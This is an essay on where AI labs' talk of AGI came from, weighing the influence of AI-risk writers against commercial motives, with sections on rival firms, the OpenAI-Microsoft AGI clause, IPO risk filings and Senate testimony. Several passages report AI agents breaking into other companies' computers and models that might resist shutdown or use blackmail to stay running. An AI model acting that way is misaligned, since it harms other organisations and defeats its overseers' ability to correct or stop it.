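| Mistral | Never | None | Its chief executive worked at DeepMind | No goal |

xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which people often list with these firms, have AI-risk ties, so neither is evidence of what happens without AI-risk ideas. Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after he signed the open letter on AI safety, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised it at its launch. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leading an effort at OpenAI to keep superhuman AI under control.

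### Firms that came before OpenAI

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, started Numenta in 2005. He had argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses one general method, learning by prediction, and that engineers could copy it. He came to AGI through neuroscience, as Hassabis partly did. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that intelligent machines wouldn't threaten our existence, because they would have the neocortex's abilities without the drives that come from older parts of the brain.

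Dileep George, who had helped found Numenta, co-founded Vicarious in 2010. Vicarious also wanted to reproduce the neocortex in software, so its founders seem to have taken the goal from Hawkins's line of research. As with DeepMind, friends of the safety community helped fund a plan that the founders already had. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund was an early investor, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation led a round in 2012, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg invested in 2014.

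Many other projects were also trying to build AGI. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active one and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search with more databases in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and counted 72 active projects in 37 countries. At least 57 of these had already been active in the three years to 2017, before OpenAI released GPT-2.

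Both surveys found that most projects did nothing visible about AGI safety, and the second found that some openly dismissed it. They included Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, Jürgen Schmidhuber's company NNAISENSE, and several projects that modelled the mind at American universities, often with military research money. These projects seem unlikely to have depended on the safety community, which didn't exist when some of them began.

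However, a project that published nothing about safety could still have gotten its goal from AI-risk writing. Fitzgerald and colleagues also counted some projects based on what the projects were building, even if they didn't use the term AGI. Most of the projects were small. Of the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI had the ties to the safety community described in earlier sections, and the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain were academic efforts to simulate brains.

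AGI was a fairly common ambition before 2020, but DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies with enough money and fame to spread it widely, both had founders who knew the literature on AI risk. The survey can't show whether that was a coincidence. Perhaps investors would have backed one of the other 70 projects if those two companies hadn't existed, or perhaps they valued the two so highly because of the idea that AGI would decide everything.

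### Masayoshi Son and John Carmack

Son comes closest to holding the entire AGI narrative independently of the safety community. In 2010, the year Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind, he presented a thirty-year vision for SoftBank that assumed computers would surpass the human brain. In Barcelona in 2017, he predicted the singularity and said it was why he was hurrying to raise money to invest. In June 2024, he told shareholders that he thought he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he expected to be 10,000 times as clever as a person within about ten years.

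By 2017 Musk and Bostrom had popularized alarm about AI, so Son may have heard some of the same ideas from them. But his 2010 plan came before Bostrom's book, so he more likely took the idea from the older futurists. Unlike a typical lab, SoftBank mainly invests in other people's technology. It has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, so Son's belief has reached the public partly through a company that did depend on AI-risk writing.

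The programmer John Carmack, who co-created the video game Doom, is harder to classify. On 14 November 2019 he announced that he was going to work on AGI (preserved in Willison, 2019). He thought AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference, "so by a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic" he should work on it.

Yudkowsky coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a variation on Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny chance that he's telling the truth makes paying look like the better bet. Yudkowsky meant this as a puzzle about what has gone wrong in the reasoning. Bostrom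 later wrote a short paper about it.

Carmack calculated that if AGI were worth $10 trillion and he had a one in 10,000 chance of bringing it about, his effort would be worth $1 billion on average. That chance is small but far larger than the one in Pascal's mugging, so he was using the phrase loosely, and perhaps as a joke.

The phrase shows that ideas from Yudkowsky's circle had reached him, but programmers were passing such terms around online by 2019, so he could have picked it up without reading Yudkowsky's essays. The reasons he gave for pursuing AGI were the technology's value and his own chance of success. He didn't mention extinction. eMarketer's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI* quotes him as saying that he stays away from discussions of AI ethics, "or even really thinking about it".

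Carmack's link to OpenAI probably matters more than the phrase. He said in a 2023 interview with the news site Dallas Innovates that he had asked Sutskever for a reading list, received about 40 research papers and worked through them. His interest therefore began after OpenAI was founded but before GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also had ties to OpenAI's friends when he raised $20 million for Keen Technologies in August 2022. According to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), his investors included Patrick Collison, who had read Altman's drafts on machine intelligence in 2015, and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

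Carmack then chose a partner from outside the safety community, Richard Sutton, who joined him in 2023 to work on AGI. Sutton had argued in an essay that general methods beat built-in knowledge. Carmack's case seems partly independent. He might not have started without OpenAI's example, but there is little sign that warnings about AI attracted him.

### DeepSeek and GPT-3

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", according to Fortune (2025), and DeepSeek began work the next month. DeepSeek would look like a copy of OpenAI from the dates alone.

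Liang's purchases began earlier. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview that May, he told the journalist Yu Lili that his fund's stock of graphics cards had grown from one to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. In 2021 the fund began building its largest computer, which cost about a billion yuan. Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for trading, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. One of his business partners, who didn't take him seriously at the time, told the Financial Times that Liang could explain his plan only by saying that it would change the game (repeated in Fortune, 2025).

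Liang gave Yu two reasons for his confidence. First, he said that a neural network's win in the 2012 image-recognition contest had shocked people in the field, and that GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that progress needed a great deal of computing power. Second, he suspected that human thinking may essentially be a process of weaving language, in which case a language model could turn into something like a human intelligence. This argument differs from Bostrom's and from the argument that a big enough network should match a brain.

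He neither said who must reach AGI first nor warned about extinction. When Yu asked why a hedge fund would pursue AGI, he said it was probably one of the hardest things the fund could attempt next, and that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason even if he had to.

Liang is therefore good evidence that scaling results could persuade someone without AI-risk ideas to pursue AGI. But OpenAI produced the result that persuaded him most, and he began hiring for DeepSeek only at the end of 2022, after ChatGPT had become popular. He also pointed out that OpenAI's early investors hadn't thought about returns either. Without OpenAI, he might well still have owned a large computer in 2021 but used it for something else.

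### Other Chinese firms

Zhipu and Moonshot also came out of research on language models. Zhipu's founders started the company in 2019 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of them, Tang Jie, led the work on Wu Dao 2.0, a 2021 model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. The chairman of the institute behind the model said at the time that big models and big computers were the way to AGI. So people around Zhipu had the idea before ChatGPT, though after GPT-3. Yang Zhilin, who had worked on language models as a student in the United States, founded Moonshot in March 2023 to build AGI. One of his milestones is a model that can keep improving without human input. This is close to Good's idea of a self-improving machine, but Yang could have arrived at it as an engineer.

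Alibaba, the online shopping and cloud computing company, adopted an AGI goal later and with a more obviously commercial motive. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective". He said that if anyone achieves AGI, the industry around it will very likely become the world's largest, according to the company's own site (Alibaba, 2025). At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2024, he had praised the speed of progress "over the past 22 months" (translated by Geopolitechs), a period that began in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

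Wu went much further in a September 2025 speech about superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from human writing, then acts in the world by using tools and writing code, and finally trains and redesigns itself until it surpasses humans. He called AGI inevitable and said people would feel history accelerate at "the moment of singularity."

Afra, a writer on Chinese technology, thought this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Her column in ChinaTalk describes a "faith gap" in China, where people constantly use the word AGI but don't believe in it. She also thinks China has no public figure like Yudkowsky or Tallinn.

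If she is right about the missing figures, Chinese safety advocates can't have given Wu his message. But she also found that the speech borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley, whose companies Chinese founders study closely. Wu's three stages end with Good's intelligence explosion, but he didn't mention losing control of it. He could have put the speech together from Altman's recent essays, which are almost as optimistic. The content is therefore mostly borrowed from Silicon Valley's optimists rather than from people there who worry about AI.

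The editor who introduced Afra's column thought Wu seemed sincere, but that the rise in Alibaba's share price probably explained the change better. Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma described the company's goal differently from Wu. In April 2025, two months after Wu had named AGI as the main objective, Ma told employees that "we're not trying to make machines more like humans" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted machines that understand people and do things people can't.

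### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Zuckerberg had many chances to take up AGI before he did. He discussed AI with Hassabis over dinner before Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, and he invested in Vicarious in 2014. But Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, says AGI was never Meta's main concern. Its product teams wanted AI for particular tasks, such as recommending posts and finding fake accounts. Yann LeCun, who founded its research division, thought AGI was a long way off, and Jerome Pesenti, its vice-president of AI until the summer of 2022, dismissed it as "technobabble".

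In January 2024 Zuckerberg said it had "become clear" that the next generation of services required "full general intelligence", because a good assistant has to reason, plan, write code and remember. He also told The Verge that he wanted to say this publicly because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. This unusually open admission suggests a more specific form of copying, in which Meta needed a grand aim because researchers had learned from OpenAI and DeepMind to expect one from an employer.

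In a caption quoted by VentureBeat, Zuckerberg promised to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly" so that everyone can benefit. This sounds like OpenAI's early promises, which some writers on AI risk had criticised as dangerous. In June 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, with many researchers from OpenAI and other rivals.

In 2023, Amazon named Rohit Prasad, who had led the AI work on its Alexa voice assistant, head scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2024, it announced an AGI laboratory in San Francisco under David Luan, a former OpenAI executive. The announcement was about building useful agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, and said little about AGI beyond the lab's name. By then, a large company could apparently name a department after AGI without claiming much about the future.

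Microsoft's case depends on two people with links to the older labs. Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI itself as part of its partnership with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). The contract also limited the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Because of these terms, and because Microsoft was paying OpenAI to pursue AGI for it, its silence about its own AGI plans between 2019 and 2025 is weak evidence of what its managers believed.

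When the companies revised the deal, Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. He had co-founded DeepMind, where his chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, had also worked. Other members came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and prefers systems for specific fields, such as medical diagnosis. He also writes that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people could contain and align, "in perpetuity", a system that keeps getting cleverer than they are.

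That passage shows more concern about AI risk than anything in Wu's speech or Zuckerberg's announcement. Suleyman may have picked up this concern from Legg at DeepMind. Microsoft is better treated as an offshoot of DeepMind than as part of the control group.

Founders who come from an AGI lab don't always adopt its goal. Arthur Mensch worked on the Chinchilla scaling study at DeepMind, then left and co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI, and compared talk about it to talk about creating God. He knew a great deal about how models improve with scale and had worked among people who expected AGI, but he built a successful competitor without adopting the goal.

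### The firms that waited

Large companies' lack of an AGI goal before 2022 is as informative as their later adoption of one. Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and Google's own research teams had money, data and excellent researchers. Alibaba announced in 2017 that it would spend $15 billion on a new research academy. The academy's subjects included machine intelligence, but AGI was not its purpose. Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 list of 72 AGI projects includes neither Alibaba nor Amazon.

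The list includes some exceptions to this pattern, such as AI groups at Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Uber, and a Facebook project called CommAI, which tried to teach machines general skills through communication. So some researchers at these companies were interested in general intelligence. But a small project inside a research division differs from a chief executive telling investors that AGI is the company's main goal, which hardly anyone at the technology giants except Son was doing.

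None of these companies adopted the AGI narrative in the 2010s, which suggests that wealth and research skill weren't enough to produce it. Pesenti's opinion of AGI when he left Meta in 2022 suggests that GPT-3's published results hadn't persuaded them either. The change came after ChatGPT. Amazon used the title within a year and Zuckerberg announced his AGI goal within 14 months, though Alibaba didn't call AGI its main objective until 2025.

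These companies may have needed a believer in AGI to go first, and the believers with enough money were at OpenAI and DeepMind. Or they may have been sensibly waiting until the technology worked, and would have changed their minds whoever released the first popular chatbot. In that case, OpenAI affected only when they adopted AGI goals. There is little evidence from these firms that could distinguish the two explanations, because they all saw ChatGPT at the same time.

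## Would commercial incentives produce AGI talk anyway?

Commercial incentives would probably produce most of the labs' AGI narrative today, even if nobody had ever worried about AI. Companies in other fields have claimed that a new technology was near, enormously valuable and vital to the nation, with no risk movement to prompt them. But they have hardly ever warned that their product might kill everyone, and until about 2015 talking about AGI brought researchers more ridicule than money. So incentives explain the spread of the AGI narrative better than its origin.

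### How talk of AGI can pay

Talking about AGI can benefit a lab in several ways. If one of these benefits were a lab's main motive, we would expect the lab to talk about AGI at particular times and to particular people.

| Motive | When a lab would talk about AGI | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for computers | Before large funding rounds, and more as bills grow | Investors and lenders |
| Recruiting | When rivals want the same researchers | Researchers |
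| Justifying a high valuation | Mostly while it has little revenue | Investors |
| Contract terms | When claiming or denying AGI changes who owns or owes what | Its business partner |
| Shaping regulation | When lawmakers are writing rules | Officials and the public |

The need to pay for computers is probably the strongest commercial motive for AGI talk. Each further gain from scaling takes far more computation than the last, so a lab that wants steady improvement has to keep multiplying its spending, usually before customers have paid for the results. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.96 billion.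 Investors who pay for this must expect demand far beyond today's, and the prospect of AGI is one reason to expect it.

OpenAI talked to investors about AGI when it first needed large sums. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI announced that its work required "a lot of capital for computational power" and that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Two months earlier, Altman had told an audience at a TechCrunch event that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. He said it had promised investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said it was what he believed.

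Anthropic made a more conventional pitch in 2023. In fundraising documents that TechCrunch obtained, the company predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic was presenting the kind of lead that Bostrom had worried about as a reason to invest early.

AGI matters less to a valuation once a company has large sales. In June 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, it expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to Fortune (2026). In November its offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Both valuations are about 22 times the latest quarter's annualized revenue. That is a high price, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that first-half revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3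 billion in a year. Someone who expected fast growth to continue could have paid this price without any opinion about AGI. OpenAI's investors in 2019 had no such figures, so they had to believe in the distant goal or in the people pursuing it.

Recruiting gives labs a reason to talk about AGI even when they have plenty of money. Zuckerberg more or less admitted this when he announced Meta's goal, and Brockman had called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. When Meta hired away several OpenAI researchers in mid-2025, Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney, reports that Anthropic's founders told investors their devotion to the company's mission was a competitive advantage, partly because it attracts talent. However, a mission like this appeals mainly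 to researchers who already think AGI is possible, and some of them got that idea from people who worry about it. So the recruiting motive may depend partly on the safety community.

AI labs could benefit from warning about AGI as well as from promising it, because warnings could influence regulation. A large lab gains from rules that it can meet but smaller rivals can't. It also gains if lawmakers concentrate on distant dangers, because rules about those cost it little now. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik calls the system that the big AI firms have proposed "tantamount to self-regulation".

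### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's most important contract gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in what counted as AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology commercially, but its rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

Profit alone doesn't easily explain this clause, because a start-up short of money wouldn't normally tell its main investor that the investor's rights will end when the work succeeds. But the clause follows naturally from OpenAI's Charter, which drew on the literature on AI risk and promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity. So the founders' beliefs about AGI helped create this commercial interest in it.

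The OpenAI Charter's test for AGI, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is too vague to settle a dispute about money. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

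Under this definition, a machine that cured cancer and gave the cure away wouldn't count as AGI, but a very profitable chatbot might. In February of the year they made that agreement, Altman had publicly defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The blog enlightenedspectator notes that this also differs from the Charter's definition.

*OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article on OpenAI's 2025 renegotiation with Microsoft, explains that OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI as early as possible, to regain control of its technology, and that Microsoft had a reason to make that difficult. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, may have been right when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company claiming to have reached AGI was engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", but he also had a financial reason to say it.

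The contract also gave OpenAI a reason to say less about AGI. By late 2024, OpenAI staff had nearly finished a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Anonymous sources told Wired that staff cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason not to publish it, according to eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The sources thought that specific claims about AI's abilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. If they were right, OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping the term vague.

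In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later they dropped this requirement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said it had given up exclusivity in return for certainty. By then, the prospect of AGI was getting in the way of ordinary business. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause of the new deal was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon.

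In September 2026, five months after the clause ended, Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived. The claim could no longer take anything away from Microsoft, so the clause can't explain why he made it, but he could still have been advertising OpenAI's new model.

### Before AGI talk paid

In 2010, someone who only wanted money had little reason to start an AGI company, as Hassabis's struggle to find investors showed. The photo-sharing app Instagram launched that year, and Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. Google paid considerably less for DeepMind two years later.

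That sale showed that a company with an AGI goal and almost no revenue could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman published his first post on AGI within weeks, which may be a coincidence. But he and Musk then set up OpenAI as a non-profit, which is an odd choice if their motive was money. It added a for-profit arm only in 2019.

Investors may also have influenced which claims about AGI became prominent by choosing whom to fund. Dozens of groups were already pursuing AGI in the 2010s. If investors favored the founders with the most exciting accounts of the future, those founders would become famous and the rest would stay obscure, even if nobody had exaggerated anything. This explanation fits Thiel's search for missionaries better than the idea that founders made up a belief in AGI to please him. But investors could choose only among people who already held the belief, and the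 ones they funded most generously, at DeepMind and OpenAI, had taken some of it from writers on AI risk.

### Hype about other technologies

In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure computer orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded companies to sell such systems, wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge would become the new wealth of nations, and that the United States could lose its position if it didn't respond to Japan's new ten-year programme to build intelligent computers.

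That year the American military's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Strategic Computing and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Sales of expert systems fell in the late 1980s, partly because the programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover.

When Yudkowsky was a small child, Feigenbaum was already warning the US government that intelligent machines would decide which countries led the world and that Japan might get them first. But he wasn't afraid that the machines would escape their owners' control.

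Makers of self-driving cars mostly exaggerated how near the technology was. In 2016, Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. About ten days later, Tesla set out to raise over $2 billion, and according to CNBC, Musk told investors self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company, more than ten times its value at the time. Tesla passed $500 billion in late 2020, when it still had no robotaxis. A promise about AI can evidently help a company's shares for years after the promised date.

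These companies also talked a great deal about the deaths that human drivers cause. Advertisers usually warn people about dangers they can avoid by buying the product, but an AI lab that warns about extinction is instead describing a danger of its own product.

Nanotechnology did have people who warned of catastrophe. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular assemblers, described how self-copying machines might consume all living things. When governments began investing heavily in nanotechnology around 2000, leading researchers rejected his warning. In a published exchange in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had campaigned for the American programme and founded a nanotube company, accused Drexler and his followers of scaring children. Smalley also had scientific reasons, since he thought such machines were impossible. But his field had money to protect,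 and its leaders rejected the warning to protect it.

### Playing AGI down

Labs also lower expectations when high ones become awkward. In January 2025, after rumours that OpenAI had built AGI, Altman told his followers on X that it hadn't and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. That August, days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

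A lab can also describe AGI without mentioning the danger. In July 2024, OpenAI was describing its progress on a five-level scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the scale to the schemes for measuring progress towards self-driving vehicles. The levels rank what an AI can do for its owner, and none concerns how well people can control it.

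Companies have less freedom to tailor their claims in a prospectus, because American law penalises false statements there. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share the concern. Anthropic told investors that Claude writes a growing share of its code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

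The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a danger from them, so its lawyers have every reason to list whatever they can think of. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, also wrote 50,400 words about its risks.

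Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger in its filing. He found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as mundane, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would take over the work of improving AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Good (1965) described this process as both a great hope and a possible threat. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has made the hope its business strategy and told investors much less about the threat. We wouldn't expect that if talk of extinction were a good way to sell shares.

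On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke of the possibility of losing control of AI and said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the offer price. His warnings didn't drive investors away, but we can't tell from the price whether they attracted any.

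### Are the warnings advertising?

Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to investors that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A reader could also take this warning as a boast about how powerful the technology is.

Several critics think the labs' warnings generally help sell their products. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and adds that the results will be terrible. Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in 2023 that AI companies wanted people to be afraid. A manager who hears that a program could end civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough to handle customer service, and that his competitors will buy it if he doesn't.

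The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, makes a broader argument in *Artificial Power* (2025), which calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If a technology is about to cure every disease or end the world, objections about electricity, jobs or privacy seem petty, and so do questions about when the company will make a profit. This argument applies equally to hopeful and frightening claims, and it can be true even if the warnings are sincere.

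The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the claims themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. They also think reaching AGI wouldn't be a milestone, since governments and businesses couldn't work out what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. In 2023, they objected that treating AI as something to lock away would mostly help the companies that already had it.

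The argument that the warnings are advertising is strongest when a lab makes them while selling something. Altman signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, when ChatGPT was getting widespread public attention, and news reports about the statement gave ChatGPT free publicity.

Commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for earlier warnings. Legg and Altman both wrote about the danger before they had AI labs to promote. People with nothing to sell have given the same warning, including MIRI, which wants the labs to stop, and Hinton after he left Google. If frightening customers were good business, we would also expect makers of cars, nuclear reactors and nanotubes to have done it, but they advertised their products' power without saying that the products might kill buyers.

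Critics can answer that a sincere warning still works as an advertisement. The labs can repeat other people's fears instead of inventing their own, and a warning is more convincing when it comes from someone the labs don't employ. I think this is the best version of the charge, but it undermines the claim that the labs' message is independent, because it implies that safety advocates wrote much of the advertising.

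### What profit would produce by itself

A lab with investors to please and no connection to the AI safety community would probably say that AGI was near, as Musk did about self-driving cars, and that it would be worth trillions. The lab would tell the government that the country's future depended on the technology, as Feigenbaum did. It might also say that whoever built AGI first would stay ahead, because investors like to hear that a company's lead will last.

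The profit motive might eventually lead an AI company to warn about losing control too, but only in a limited way. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, any company selling similar agents would have to tell investors that its own might break into somebody else's computers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic did so, and also warned that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay running. A company could learn about such behaviour from its own tests and accidents, although researchers worried about alignment designed many of those tests. But a warning that software might break into a computer is like a car maker's warning about faulty brakes. Warning of human extinction requires a further theory about what a much cleverer machine would want and do, and companies have no commercial reason to develop one.

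Eddie Wu's 2025 speech at Alibaba is probably a good example of the AGI talk that the profit motive alone would produce. He promised superintelligence and heavy spending on data centres, but did not mention the risk of humans losing control of AI.

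## How do lab leaders take the AGI story to governments?

Lab leaders tell governments about AGI in hearings, private meetings and written submissions, usually more cautiously than on their blogs. In 2023 they said powerful AI was dangerous and asked for regulation. By 2025 they mostly wanted chips, electricity and lighter rules so that the United States could stay ahead of China. In 2026, after their systems had broken into other companies' computers, they asked for safety standards again. Once people were using ChatGPT, lab leaders could get officials' attention without safety advocates, but advocates helped make some officials take the risk of extinction seriously.

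### Altman before the Senate

OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified at a Senate hearing on AI in 2016 and spoke to a House committee about AGI in 2018, before the company was famous, but little came of either appearance. On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's head of privacy and trust. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

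Altman hardly presented OpenAI to the Senate as a company that existed to build AGI. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) introduced it as a company that studies, builds and deploys AI, and he didn't mention AGI in his spoken opening either.

In the first round of questions the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman didn't correct him. He talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus was the first person at the hearing to mention AGI, which he said would replace a large share of human jobs but might be fifty years away. He also pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and doubted that it was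 unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but didn't describe how.

So Blumenthal read Altman's most extreme claim in Altman's own words and thought it was about something else. Altman could easily have explained that he meant extinction. Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which mentions existential risk directly.

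Altman was more open about AGI when Senator Mazie Hirono asked how a licensing scheme could work. He said that today's models didn't need a new agency, but that governments should treat AGI as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Hirono immediately agreed that AGI could cause major harms.

When Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific rules, Altman made three requests:

- A new agency should license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and be able to take the licence away.
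- Models should have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they can copy themselves and escape.
- Independent experts should check that companies meet the standards.

He said the easiest way to decide who needs a licence would be to measure the computation used in training, but he preferred to look at what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He also wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and thought the United States could use its power over the chip supply to get other countries to cooperate.

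The senators brought up China before Altman did. Lindsey Graham told him that no world organisation would get this right without dealing with China. Altman raised it only when Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a regulator. He said one danger was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In 2023 he was using China as a reason to regulate carefully, not to avoid regulation.

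Montgomery provides a rough comparison, because IBM has no founders from the AI safety community. She called AI "just a tool", asked for rules on particular risky uses, and opposed a new agency, which annoyed Graham. So a company could be invited to the hearing without talking about AGI or catastrophe. But Blumenthal told Altman that the committee wanted him there because he had drawn attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". ChatGPT made the senators want to hear from OpenAI, and Altman's warnings, some of which he had learned from Bostrom, made them trust him more.

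### Amodei's two or three years

Ten weeks later Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee, beside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to American national security within two to three years, without using the term AGI.

He based this on a simple estimate. The power of an AI system, he wrote, depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

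- the number of chips used to train it, which was growing by two to five times a year
- the speed of those chips, which doubled every one to two years
- the effectiveness of the algorithms, which doubled roughly every year

Multiplying these gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or between 180 and 8,000 times in three years. But these numbers describe what goes into a system, and scaling laws show that huge increases in computation produce much smaller reductions in a model's error. Amodei's forecast about danger therefore needed separate evidence.

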